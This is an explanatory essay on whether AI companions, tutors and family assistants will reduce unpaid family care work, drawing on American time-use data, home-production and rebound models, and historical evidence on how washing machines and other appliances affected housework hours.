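# How AI care and tutoring tools will change who does family care work

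## What is family care labor, and which AI tools affect it?

Companies now sell parents talking toys, homework chatbots and assistants that keep the family calendar, often promising to lighten the work at home. To judge whether one of these products will save time, a parent first has to know what that work consists of and how much of it there is.

Family care labor is the unpaid work people do for their families. In homes with children, most of it is raising them and doing the housework and planning that this involves. Economists call this kind of unpaid work home production, and they count an activity as work if the family could pay someone else to do it. By that test, Americans spend about as much time on unpaid work as on paid work, according to *The Shrinking Cushion of Unpaid Care* (Gautham and Folbre, 2026).

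*Comparing childcare measures in the ATUS and earlier time-diary studies*, published by Allard, Bianchi and colleagues in 2007, includes a sample diary in which two hours of an ordinary evening contain every part of family care labor. From 5:00 to 5:45 a parent rides the train home with a child. From 5:45 to 6:15 they do the child's homework together, and from 6:15 to 7:00 the parent makes dinner while looking after the child. The homework is primary childcare, time in which looking after a child is the main activity. Feeding, bathing and reading aloud are also primary childcare. The train ride and the cooking are secondary childcare, because the adult has a child in their care while mainly doing something else. The cooking is also housework.

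Now suppose the parent, while stirring a pot, remembers that a school form is due on Friday, thinks of two people who could collect the child on Thursday, and chooses the neighbor. This is cognitive labor, often called the mental load. *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (Daminger, 2019) divides it into four activities: anticipating a need, identifying options for meeting it, deciding, and monitoring the result. The study is based on 70 interviews with members of 35 couples, who also logged their decisions over 24 hours. Examples in Behavioral Scientist's *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters* include watching the toilet paper supply, selecting a daycare center, and reminding a partner whose turn it is to drive the carpool.

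These kinds of work overlap, so adding up the time spent on each would count some minutes twice. The two hours above include 30 minutes of primary childcare and 90 minutes of secondary childcare. Forty-five of those 90 minutes are also housework, and planning takes up an unknown amount of that time.

### How time diaries work, and what they miss

Mothers and fathers give different answers about who does more of the care work. Minkin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *For Working Parents, the Boundary Between Work and Family Is Often Blurred*, surveyed 2,242 American working parents in March 2026. Among those in couples where the mother and father both work full time, 63% of mothers said they did more of the day-to-day parenting than their partner, but only 41% of fathers said the mother did more.

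Researchers put more trust in the time diary, a record of everything a person did in one day and how long each activity took. The main American source is the American Time Use Survey, which the Census Bureau runs for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2025 its interviewers spoke by telephone with about 6,100 people, one per household, about what they had done the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. For most activities, they also asked where the person was and who else was there. When someone reported doing two things at once, the interviewer asked which was the main one.

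Coders then sort the main activities into categories, and their rules affect the totals. Under the definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), making breakfast for a son is a household activity, watching television with a child is leisure, and keeping an eye on a son in the swimming pool is primary childcare. Time a parent spends sitting beside a child who is talking to a chatbot could plausibly be counted in any of several categories, depending on how the parent describes it.

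The survey's first weakness is its handling of simultaneous tasks. It records no second activities except the care of children under 13. Once the diary is complete, interviewers ask at what times a child was "in your care." Earlier American studies instead asked people what else they were doing. Allard and colleagues compared one of these, from 2000, with the American Time Use Survey of 2003–04 and found 0.8 hours of secondary childcare a day in the older study and 5.8 in the newer one. The two surveys agreed closely on primary childcare and on total time with children, so the gap must come mostly from the wording of the question. Few parents seem to think of minding a child when asked what else they were doing.

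In *Beyond the clock*, the economist Nancy Folbre (2023) argues that counting only explicit activities seriously understates what childcare demands of parents and what it contributes to the economy. Supervision meets the same test as any other work, since families pay babysitters largely to be there. It still counts as work if the parent enjoys the time or does laundry during it. Folbre cites a study, reported by the economist Margaret Reid in 1934, in which mothers of infants were away from the baby, and so free of responsibility for it, for an average of 41 minutes a day. *The Temporal Demands of Parental Child Care* found that, in American diaries from 2004 to 2019, the time parents probably spent on supervision was 2.9 times the time they spent on active care. Supervision time also had a stronger negative relation to mothers' hours of paid work than active care did.

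The broad measure, however, counts very different hours equally. An hour watching a film while a ten-year-old is upstairs counts the same as an hour cooking with a toddler underfoot. Folbre (2020), in *Responsibility Time*, also concedes that it is unclear how accurately people answer the "in your care" question, and regrets that interviewers ask nothing similar about sick or frail relatives. Secondary childcare is probably a poor measure of effort and best read as a measure of constraint, meaning the hours when an adult is not free to leave the house. It also undercounts those hours, because the official count stops when the last child under 13 goes to sleep, even though the parents still cannot leave.

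Planning is the part of family care work that time-use surveys measure least well. The Council on Contemporary Families' *Managing the Household is a Stressor for Mothers But Not Fathers* points out that planning is often hidden because a parent can work out the children's schedules in their head. The American Time Use Survey has a category for household management, which includes paperwork and planning a party, but adults living with children reported only nine minutes a day of it in 2025. That figure seems too low to be a credible measure of the mental load.

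Interviewers speak to one person per household about one day, so a diary also cannot show whether a new tool has shifted a task from one partner to the other.

### How much care labor American households do

With those cautions, the 2025 diaries give a baseline. Adults living with a child under 6 spent 2.3 hours a day on primary childcare, and those whose youngest child was between 6 and 17 spent 47 minutes. Adults living with a child under 13 spent 5.1 hours a day on secondary childcare, mostly during leisure (1.9 hours) or household activities (1.2 hours). The table shows the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for women and men, which cover all adults in the household, including any grandparents or grown siblings. "Household activities" includes gardening, pet care and repairs.

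| Daily average, 2025 | Women | Men | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary childcare, child under 6 at home | 2.8 hours | 1.7 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Primary childcare, youngest child 6 to 17 | 61 minutes | 32 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Secondary childcare, child under 13 at home | 5.7 hours | 4.3 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Household activities, child under 18 at home | 2.6 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
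| Household management, within household activities | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |

Women did more of every activity in the table. The gap in secondary childcare is mostly on weekdays, when women did 4.9 hours and men did 3.0, compared with 7.9 and 7.2 on weekends and holidays. Women also seem to do more of the cognitive labor, which the diaries barely record. Daminger's *What's on Her Mind* finds that women do most of it in different-sex couples, even when the couple aspires to equality.

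The 2025 figures include no diaries for September 30 to November 11 because a federal government shutdown stopped the interviews. The Bureau weighted the later diaries to represent the missing weeks and says it cannot quantify the effect.

### Which tools touch which work

Three kinds of AI product affect this work. An AI companion is a chatbot, toy or robot designed to talk with a child and keep them company. It could take over some play, but adults living with a child under 6 spend only about 34 minutes a day on play as a main activity. They spend 5.3 hours a day on secondary childcare, which means looking after a child while mainly doing something else. A companion would therefore free much time only if it reduced the need for supervision, which depends on whether a parent can safely stop listening out for the child.

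An AI tutor is a program that explains material to a learner, asks questions and corrects mistakes in conversation. It affects a small part of primary childcare. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day parents spent caring for and helping household children*, mothers whose youngest child is between 6 and 12 spend 16 minutes a day on activities related to the children's education, and fathers spend 3. The average household therefore has little time to save. But these averages include weekends, holidays and parents who never help with homework, so a family that struggles with homework every night has more to gain.

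The third product, the AI family assistant, handles schedules, messages, meals, shopping and advice, so it mainly affects cognitive labor. Some of that labor spills into paid work. In the survey by Minkin and colleagues, 81% of mothers and 62% of fathers who work full time said they at least sometimes take care of parenting tasks while on the job. The question's examples were coordinating activities, shopping for children's supplies, communicating with teachers and scheduling appointments (Pew Research Center, 2026), which closely match the tasks a family assistant handles. Diaries measure this kind of work least well, so an assistant might help a great deal without any visible change in the statistics.

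Much of the day's care work falls outside all three. Adults in homes with a child under 6 spend 2.3 hours a day on primary childcare. Feeding, bathing, dressing and other physical care take up 58 minutes of that, more than any other single category. These adults spend almost as long preparing food and cleaning up after it. An assistant can choose the recipe, but a person still has to do the cooking and cleaning.

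When a tool does affect care work, it can reduce the total hours, shift the work to another task or person, or increase the total. Suppose an AI tutor takes over the half hour of homework from the sample evening. If the parent reads a novel instead and nobody picks up other care work, total hours of family care labor fall. If the parent spends the half hour checking the tutor's explanations, or an older sister now sits with the child, the work has shifted. If good explanations become so easy to get that the family adds a nightly practice session with a parent present, the total may rise. Several of these can happen in one home in the same week. Total hours and time spent on particular tasks can also move in opposite directions over decades. Gautham and Folbre report that household hours of unpaid work have declined since the 1960s, while Allard and colleagues conclude that time in primary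 childcare rose between 1985 and 2003.

### Hours and burden

Parents who want time back may not want fewer hours with their children. In the March 2026 survey, 56% of working parents said they spend too little time with their children, and 3% said too much. Among parents working full time, 60% said too little. The share of working parents saying too little was 52% in 2017 and 44% in October 2020, when many parents were working from home because of the pandemic and the question was worded slightly differently.

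Time and burden should therefore be measured separately. A tool that took over an hour of reading to a child would reduce care labor by as much as one that took over an hour on hold with the pediatrician, but many parents would count only the second as relief. Parents with a child under 6 also average only about four minutes a day of reading to children as a main activity, so there is little time to save there. With cognitive labor, it is just as likely that a tool would save little time but bring real relief. Daminger describes this labor as taxing, often invisible even to the person doing it, and a frequent source of conflict between partners. Taking over the reminders might free only a few minutes and still be worth more to a couple than a shorter bath time.

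The same survey suggests that help at home could solve only part of parents' lack of time with their children. Of the parents who said they have too little time with their children, 65% called their work obligations a major reason. Other family or household obligations, the only part of the problem a household tool could directly reduce, were a major reason for 25% and a minor one for another 48%.

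## When does a labor-saving tool reduce hours of work at home?

In 1945 and 1946 the Rural Electrification Authority timed American farm wives doing laundry. A 38-pound load took about four hours to wash by hand and 41 minutes with electric equipment, according to *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024). But weekly laundry time also depends on the number of loads. A family that went from one load a week by hand to six by machine would spend slightly longer on laundry than before. Daminger notes in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that academics still disagree about whether modern appliances save time.

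### When equipment gets cheaper

Economic theory allows for either answer. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, sets out a small model in which a household divides its time between paid work, work at home and leisure. It spends its wages on market goods and on equipment for the home, then combines the equipment with its own labor to make home goods, such as cooked meals and clean clothes:

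home goods = [θK^ρ + (1 − θ)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the amount of equipment, and N is the hours of work at home. θ is the weight given to equipment, and ρ, which is always below 1, determines how easily equipment can replace labor. Economists usually express that ease as the elasticity of substitution, e = 1/(1 − ρ). If equipment becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the household uses about e% more of it for each hour of labor.

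Ramey shows that the effect of cheaper equipment depends on whether e is above or below 1:

- If e is above 1, market hours rise relative to home hours. Equipment replaces labor easily, so the household buys much more of it and does less by hand.
- If e equals 1, the ratio stays the same. The household makes more home goods, and the extra output takes up exactly the time that the equipment saves.
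- If e is below 1, market hours fall relative to home hours. Equipment is of little use without someone to work it, so a household that wants more home goods has to put in more labor too.

Suppose, for illustration, that a household works 20 hours a week at home, its equipment costs a quarter of what those hours would earn in wages, and the price of equipment then halves. In Ramey's model, work at home falls to about 16.7 hours if e is 2, stays at 20 if e is 1, and rises to about 21.2 if e is 0.5. Leisure does not change, so paid work makes up the difference. Doubling wages would have the same effect on hours, because only the ratio of wages to equipment prices matters. Ramey's rough estimate of e for the United States is 0.8, but Ramey calls it merely suggestive.

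Ramey built the model to test a popular explanation of why women moved into paid work. In *Engines of Liberation*, Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005) argue that new household appliances helped free women from the home in the twentieth century. According to Ramey, the economists Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan traced this result to the assumptions that people cannot adjust their paid hours in small steps and that equipment and labor at home combine only in fixed proportions.

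Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan also worked out their own versions, which Ramey summarizes. In these, e is 1, and better technology at home raises market hours only if home goods and market goods are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. If they are substitutes, market hours fall. A home tutoring program that replaces a paid tutoring center would be a substitute, since the family moves the tutoring home and needs less income to pay for it. If the program instead made paid summer courses more worthwhile, parents might work longer hours to pay for them.

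Two features of Ramey's model limit its use for studying AI tools. It treats the household as a single decision-maker, so it cannot show which partner's hours change. It also assumes that the household always devotes the same share of its resources to home goods, so if each one takes half the resources to make, the household wants exactly twice as many. Families may respond far less or far more than that to an easier way of doing homework.

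### A simpler rule

A simpler rule lets the response vary. Suppose a tool multiplies output per hour by a. If the family wanted no more than before, its hours would fall to 1/a of the old level. Now suppose that the amount it wants grows as well, to a^n times the old amount, where n measures how strongly wants respond. The hours needed are the amount wanted divided by the output per hour:

new hours = old hours × a^n ÷ a = old hours × a^(n − 1)

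Hours fall if n is below 1, stay the same if n is exactly 1, and rise if n is above 1.

Energy economists use the same rule to work out how much fuel an efficient machine will save. In the version in *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006), a 10% gain in fuel efficiency cuts gasoline use by about 9% if it leads people to drive 1% more. If people respond so strongly that total energy use rises, economists call the result "backfire." Dimitropoulos and Sorrell argue that a parallel rebound exists for time.

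To apply the rule to homework, again with invented figures, suppose a parent spends 60 minutes an evening helping a child. An AI tutor cuts the hands-on part to 20 minutes but adds 15 minutes of checking time, when the parent sets up, watches and corrects the tutor. The same amount of help now takes 35 minutes, so a is 60/35, or about 1.71.

| Response of wants (n) | Help the family now wants | Parent's time per evening |
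|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same as before | 35 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1.31 times as much | 46 minutes |
| 1 | 1.71 times as much | 60 minutes |
| 1.3 | 2.02 times as much | 71 minutes |

The tutor is the same in every row, but the parent saves 14 minutes when n is 0.5 and loses 11 minutes when n is 1.3.

In this example, reducing the need for checking saves parents time only if their wants respond weakly. If the tutor were reliable enough to need no checking, a would rise to 3. The parent would then spend 35 minutes an evening instead of 46 if n is 0.5, but 83 minutes instead of 71 if n is 1.3.

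n is unlikely to stay constant. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound from better heating to shrink quickly once a room is warmer than 22°C, and they note that rebounds tend to be larger in low-income households, which are further from having all the warmth they want. Homework time is also limited, by the child's bedtime. A family that has never been able to get much help might respond strongly to a first tutor but hardly at all to a better one.

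### What a forecaster has to estimate

To apply the rule to a real product, a forecaster has to estimate how much time the tool displaces, how much time it adds for checking, how people's standards change in response, and who did the task before.

A tool saves only the time a person would otherwise have spent on the work, which may be much less than the time the tool is in use. For example, a child might talk to a tutor for an hour, but the parent saves no time if they would have been cooking anyway.

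Evidence on this from real homes is scarce, but *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) analyzed browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Households that choose to use ChatGPT may differ from the rest in many ways, so Blank and colleagues predicted adoption from the sites each household had visited in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They found that adoption left time on productive sites, such as those for education, shopping and job search, about the same, but raised the leisure share of browsing by about 30 percentage points. They infer that ChatGPT made productive tasks online 76% to 176% more efficient.

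That efficiency gain is estimated with a model, because browsing records show how long people spent on a site but not what they got done. Blank and colleagues expected productive browsing to grow along with total browsing, and they attribute the shortfall to efficiency. The gain may well be real, but time on productive sites did not fall. The extra leisure online must therefore have come out of time the records do not cover, such as time on phones or away from screens. The study supports the idea that chatbots speed up online household tasks, but it is weak evidence that they reduce the hours people spend on those tasks, and it has no data on hands-on care.

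A parent who reads every explanation the tutor gives will spend more time checking as the child uses it more, as the worked example assumes. Setup mostly takes time only once. Blank and colleagues show that adopting a tool is worthwhile only if the time saved exceeds the time spent learning it and setting it up. If the family in the example wants no more help than before, it saves 25 minutes an evening, so it would recover five hours of setup after 12 evenings. For a family that needs homework help twice a month, 12 evenings would take half a year.

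In the rule, n is how much standards respond, and it is probably the hardest of the four to estimate. Evidence from paid work suggests that it can be close to zero. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found, from a survey of Korean workers, that generative AI reduced their working time by 3.8%. Workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more, because they took most of the gain as leisure on the job. This result may not hold at home, because an employee who finishes the assigned work early has a natural place to stop, while a parent can nearly always find something else that might help a child. Other families may also add to the pressure to do more, for example when children compete for school places.

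Comparing families that bought an AI tutor with families that did not could easily overestimate n, because parents who already plan to do more schoolwork with their children may be the first to subscribe. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell describe the same problem with cars. People who expect to drive long distances may choose efficient models, which makes it look as if efficiency caused all of the extra driving.

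The same tool can cut family care labor in one home and raise it in another, depending on who did the task before. Suppose a paid tutor used to give the 60 minutes of help. If the family replaces the tutor with an AI tutor and the parent takes on the 35 minutes of hands-on help and checking, the family saves money, but its unpaid work rises from zero to 35 minutes an evening. If a grandmother used to help, the family's total falls by 25 minutes, but the parent still does 35 minutes more than before. Ramey raises a similar possibility about household appliances, which may have replaced the work of servants more than that of housewives.

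### Why care differs from laundry

Part of the value of care lies in who gives it, whereas few people mind whether a person or a machine washed their socks. Reading a bedtime story counts as home production because a babysitter can do it. But if a child wants her father to read, a talking toy that reads the same story doesn't give her the same thing, because his time is part of what she wants. For this kind of care, a stays close to 1 however good the toy's voice becomes. In the homework example, the parent might spend most of the 20 minutes left by the tutor sitting with a tired child and noticing when she is about to give up, in which case a better tutor would not reduce that time much.

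Some care is also enjoyable to provide. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell list among the criticisms of household models that they leave out the satisfaction people may get from producing a service as well as from consuming it. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, studies paid jobs where workers voluntarily give unpaid time to tasks they like. An employer who pays by the hour can set a minimum for such a task but cannot stop workers from adding to it. At home there is no employer, so a parent who likes reading aloud may keep doing it after buying a device that can do it.

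Not all childcare is a pleasure, though. Ramey cites a survey from the 1920s in which 55% of American farm wives said cooking was the work they enjoyed most, and only 13% said caring for children. In 1985 Americans still rated cooking above childcare. Laundry and cleaning came at or near the bottom both times. Parents will probably differ in which parts of care they want to hand over.

Time saved on one part of care may also go into another. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the rest, so a worker relieved of one task spends more time on the others. A parent whose child practices spelling with an AI tutor might likewise use the half hour this saves to talk with the child about school. Total care labor would not fall, but the many parents who want more time with their children would welcome the change.

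*Child skill production* (Caucutt, Lochner and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring e for raising children. It uses American survey data on children aged 5 to 12 to estimate how easily families swap parents' time for things they buy to help a child learn, such as books, toys, lessons and tutoring. Most of the estimates fall between 0.2 and 0.5, well below 1. When these purchases became cheaper in a simulation, families bought more of them and also spent more time with the child, though purchases rose much more than time did.

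These estimates use 2002 and 2007 survey data on families with working parents who already bought such products, none of which could hold a conversation. A child using a workbook often needs a parent alongside, but may need one less often with a tutor that answers questions, so e could be higher for AI. It would have to be much higher to change the prediction. If e is still around 0.5, cheap AI tutors would lead parents to spend slightly more time on their children's learning.

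## Did washing machines and other appliances cut housework?

In 1890, 24% of American households had running water and 8% had electricity. By 1950 the shares were 83% and 94%, according to Cardia's *Household Technology* (2008), and most homes also had appliances such as electric irons, vacuum cleaners, refrigerators and washing machines. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether women spent fewer hours on housework as a result.

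### Vanek's finding

In the 1920s and 1930s, federally funded researchers asked thousands of American housewives, mostly on farms, to keep a time diary for a week. In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek compared twelve of these studies with a national survey from 1965. She concluded that full-time housewives in the mid-1960s spent slightly more time on housework than those of the 1920s. Women with jobs did less than their mothers and grandmothers had. Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, gives Vanek's weekly totals as 55 hours for women without jobs and 26 for women with them.

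Ramey later went back to the original studies and broke the totals down by task. The three groups of housewives in the table lived in households of almost the same size, just over four people.

| Hours a week | Farm housewives, 1920s | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and cleaning up | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and care of the house | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
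| Washing, ironing, mending and sewing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Looking after children and other people | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

The total time spent on housework hardly changed, but the mix of tasks changed considerably. Housewives in 1965 spent about eight fewer hours a week on food and clothes combined than town housewives had in the 1920s, and about six more hours on shopping, paperwork and driving.

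Some economists dismissed Vanek's result because the women in the early diaries were not a fair sample of American housewives. According to Ramey, W. Keith Bryant reweighted the figures to correct for this and found that housework fell by about four hours a week between the 1920s and the late 1960s. Ramey extended Bryant's method to different data and got almost the same answer. Vanek's claim therefore needs only a small correction for full-time housewives up to 1965.

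### Cowan on lost helpers and higher standards

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan offered an explanation in *More Work for Mother* (1983) and in a later article, "Less Work for Mother?", in *Invention & Technology*. Laundry is one of her main cases. The average time spent on it was 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964, although electric washers had become common in between. Just over a quarter of families in Zanesville, Ohio, had one in 1926, and by 1941, 52% of American households owned one or could use one in their building.

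In the 1920s, many families had someone other than the housewife do at least some of their washing. Some households, even a few very poor ones, employed a laundress, and nearly every urban neighborhood had a mechanized commercial laundry. Once washing at home took little effort, buying a machine looked cheaper than paying for laundry every week, because the housewife's own time cost the family no money. Housewives then did without pay the work that laundresses and laundry workers had done for wages.

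Servants became scarcer in the same years. The number of people in household service fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million. The number of servants per thousand households fell from 98.9 in 1900 to 58 in 1920. Ramey estimates that servants did an average of eight hours of work a week per household in 1900, counting those without servants, and one hour by 1950. A wife in Muncie, Indiana, told the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd in the 1920s that "my labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid."

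How much appliances reduced the number of servants is unclear. Laws restricting immigration cut off the main supply of servants in the 1920s, and some families probably bought a vacuum cleaner because they could no longer find a maid. The loss of servants also doesn't explain most of why housewives' hours barely fell. Even in 1900 there was only about one servant for every ten households, and in a large Department of Agriculture diary study from the 1920s and 1930s, 90% of the rural households had no hired help. The housewives in those households had no servants' work to take over, yet they worked about as many hours as housewives in 1965.

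For families like these, Cowan points to rising standards. Once a tool made housework easier, people wanted more done, or done better. Men gave up removable collars and cuffs, so somebody had to wash and iron the whole shirt. Housewives began changing both sheets every week instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one fresh one. Families that had beaten their rugs twice a year vacuumed them every week, often in bigger homes with more carpet. By the 1980s, Cowan estimates, the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had.

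The Rural Electrification Authority's timings from the 1940s give a rough idea of how strongly families responded. Greenwood and colleagues report that ironing a 38-pound load took 4.5 hours with old-fashioned irons and 1.75 hours with an electric one. Washing and ironing together fell from 8.5 hours to just under 2.5, so a housewife could do about 3.5 times as much laundry in an hour. At those speeds, 5.8 hours a week by hand would do 26 pounds of laundry, and 6.2 hours with electric equipment would do 97 pounds, or 3.7 times as much. Under the rule from the previous section, n, the response of wants, is then just above 1. The timings come from a single farm wife. Some of the extra 71 pounds was also laundry that other people used to wash for pay, so n was probably somewhat lower.

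Cowan's laundry figures seem to clash with the table above, in which time on clothes fell by more than four hours a week, but Ramey's category includes mending and sewing. If both sets of figures are right, nearly all of the saving came from mending and sewing, as families bought ready-made clothes instead of making and repairing their own. The washing machine would then have saved the average housewife no time, though it did spare her the scrubbing and wringing. Cowan stresses this difference between effort and time. A housewife with machines in 1950 could, without exhausting herself, give her family the middle-class standard of living that had required a staff of three or four in 1850.

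### Mokyr on germs and housework

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that the standards Cowan describes rose because people came to believe that housework kept their families alive. From about 1830, reformers used the new science of statistics to link dirt with disease. After 1865 the germ theory explained the link, and between 1880 and 1900 researchers identified the organism behind another disease about once a year. The discovery of vitamins in the early twentieth century made diet part of a careful mother's job too. Doctors, reformers and teachers of the new subject of home economics told women that they could prevent child deaths that families had previously put down to fate or Providence.

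Mokyr puts the argument into a condition for how a household divides its time between housework and leisure, with hours of paid work fixed:

U_H × H_D × (A − ε) + U_D = U_L

U_H is how much the household values a little more health, and H_D is how much health an extra hour of housework produces. A measures how accurately the best science of the day describes that effect, and ε measures how far this household's beliefs lag behind the science. U_D is how much the household likes or dislikes the housework itself, and U_L is the value of an extra hour of leisure. When a mother learns that germs cause diphtheria, ε falls and the left side rises. She then does more housework until leisure is scarce enough that the two sides are equal again. If she is persuaded that cleanliness matters more than it does, A − ε rises above 1 and she cleans more than her family's health requires.

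The same condition helps explain why a labor-saving machine can fail to save time. Scrubbing sheets by hand is unpleasant, which makes U_D strongly negative. A washing machine makes laundry less unpleasant, so U_D moves closer to zero and the household chooses to do more laundry.

Mokyr's account fits the spread of vacuum cleaners and washing machines well, but Daminger points out that no one has proved a causal link between the appliances and the new concern with cleanliness. Mokyr himself says the germ theory was largely accepted by 1914, before almost all of the surviving diaries were written. So it may explain why housewives of the 1920s already worked more than 50 hours a week at home, but it explains less well why their daughters still did in 1965. Mokyr suggests that antibiotics, which made infections far less dangerous after the Second World War, may have let people relax their standards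 of cleanliness and contributed to the later fall in housework.

### Lebergott's error and Ramey's estimates

Most economists who believed that housework had fallen sharply relied on Stanley Lebergott, who estimated a drop of around 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey checked the sources of his early figures. One was a 1917 dissertation by John Leeds, who had surveyed 60 Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914. The housewives said they spent 56 hours a week on housework and family care. Another table gives 102 hours for the whole household, including 46 hours worked by other family members and paid help. Lebergott treated this total as the housewife's own hours. His other source was a 1904 book by the social reformer Charlotte Perkins Gilman, in which she assumed a 12-hour day for a hypothetical example.

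To replace these figures, Ramey used a study of housewives in the 1920s to estimate how their hours depended on their circumstances. A woman with no children and at least some high school education spent about 44 hours a week on home production. Each child added nearly 2 hours, a youngest child aged 1 to 5 added another 7, and a baby under 1 added 17. Women who had not attended high school did about 6 hours more. Electricity and plumbing made no measurable difference. Ramey then applied these estimates to census data on American housewives for each decade from 1900 to 1960.

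This method assumes that appliances had no effect before 1960, so its estimates cannot show that they had none. But the assumption fits later data well. The method predicts 52.5 hours a week for married housewives in 1960, and the first national survey, in 1965, found 51.8. Working backward from the 1965 survey to the 1920s gives a figure within an hour of what women recorded then. In a 1943 study of small Mississippi towns, Black and white homemakers both spent around 53 hours a week on housework, although most of the Black families had no water supply in the house and only 2 of the 39 poorest had a kitchen sink.

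Poor women without appliances seem to have kept their housework hours down by producing less at home. They had fewer rooms to clean, and their families ate more bakery bread and canned food and wore dirtier clothes.

Ramey also estimated hours for women with jobs, men, children and older people. The table gives the results for selected years.

| Hours of home production a week | 1900 | 1965 | 1975 | 2005 |
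|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18 to 64 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 29.3 |
| Men aged 18 to 64 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| All adults aged 18 to 64 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Whole population, including children | 16.4 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 18.5 |

Women's weekly housework fell by about 6 hours between 1900 and 1965 and by about another 12 by 2005. Men's rose by 13 hours over the whole period, so the average for working-age adults ended only slightly below where it began. Across the whole population, housework per person rose by about two hours a week, partly because there were proportionally fewer children, who do little housework. Total hours per household fell by 38%, but the average household shrank by 44%.

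The figures for men are less certain than those for housewives. The estimate of about three hours a week for the early decades comes mostly from records that wives kept in the 1920s, and Ramey filled in the years between surveys. Doubling it for employed men in 1900 would raise the average for all adults aged 18 to 64 by only 1.4 hours, but the later increase in men's housework would look smaller. A shorter working week may account for some of that increase. Between 1965 and 2005, employed men's paid work fell by 3.6 hours a week and their housework rose by about 5.

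Half of the century's fall in women's hours came in the ten years after 1965, too late for Vanek's study to cover. Cowan wrote that housewives' hours were still about the same in 1980, but in the diaries, married women without jobs went from 51.8 hours a week in 1965 to 43.5 in 1975. Smaller families explain little of the drop. After adjusting for family and education, Ramey found that time on laundry and other clothing care fell by three hours a week and time on cooking and cleaning up fell by two, while time on childcare did not fall.

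The washing machine probably didn't cause that drop, because 75% of homes with electricity already had one in 1952. Ramey suggests dishwashers, frozen dinners and polyester, which needs little ironing. The contraceptive pill and the women's movement are other possible causes, and nobody has separated their effects.

### What Gershuny and Harms add

The early diaries survived in better condition than Vanek or Ramey knew. Gershuny and Harms (2016) recovered many of the originals from the US National Archives for *Housework now takes much less time*. The diaries had names and addresses attached, so the researchers could find more than 93% of the women in the 1920 or 1930 census and learn about their households. They compared these diaries with those of rural women in later surveys, covering 85 years. Time spent on cooking and cleaning fell continuously, partly offset by increases in childcare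 and shopping.

Gershuny and Harms present this as a refutation of Vanek, but much of the disagreement is about dates and definitions. Vanek compared the 1920s with the 1960s, while Gershuny and Harms include later decades. Ramey's figures show the same shift from cooking and clothes to shopping and care, which had begun by 1965. Time spent on the core chores clearly declined, but the total time full-time housewives spent on everything a family needs hardly fell until 1965, after which it fell steeply.

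They still differ about causes. Ramey attributes the small decline among housewives before 1965 to smaller families and better education. Gershuny and Harms used Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups' averages into a part due to their circumstances, such as the number of children or hours of paid work, and a part due to women in the same circumstances spending their time differently. They found that the second part made up most of the change, and they credit labor-saving technology with some of it. That is plausible, but the second part also includes every other influence the method leaves unexplained, such as prepared food, more help from husbands and lower standards of cleaning, so the method can't be used to work out how much of the change is due to machines.

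Time spent on core chores kept falling in recent decades. Married couples did 33.3 hours of housework a week in 1983 and 23.2 in 2015, according to figures from the economist Frank Stafford in the World Economic Forum's *Teen boys and girls in the US now do equal amounts of housework* (2020). Wives' hours fell from 26.9 to 15.4, which implies that husbands' hours rose by only about an hour and a half. Stafford attributes part of the decline to dishwashers and prepared food. Ramey's total for working-age adults rose slightly between 1985 and 2005, probably because it also includes childcare and shopping.

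### Did appliances bring women into paid work?

If appliances did free women's time, more women might have taken jobs. The share of married American women in the labor force rose from 5.6% in 1900 to 51% in 1980. Greenwood and colleagues' *Engines of Liberation* simulates an economy in which families decide each year whether to buy appliances and whether the wife should work. When appliance prices fell and the gap between women's and men's pay narrowed as they had historically, married women's employment in the simulation rose by 51 percentage points. Cheaper appliances alone raised it by 28 points and the narrower pay gap alone by 10, while the remaining 13 appeared only when both changes happened together.

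The simulation shows that appliances could have had a large effect if households behave as the model assumes. But the model also assumes that appliances save a great deal of time, and the main historical evidence Greenwood and colleagues cite for this is Lebergott's estimate that housework fell from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975. Adamopoulou and colleagues still used these figures in 2024, sixteen years after Ramey corrected them. The model also assumes that women do all the housework, so it can't account for the increase in men's hours. Between 1900 and 1960, when most of the appliances arrived, Americans' total hours of paid work fell relative to their hours of work at home.

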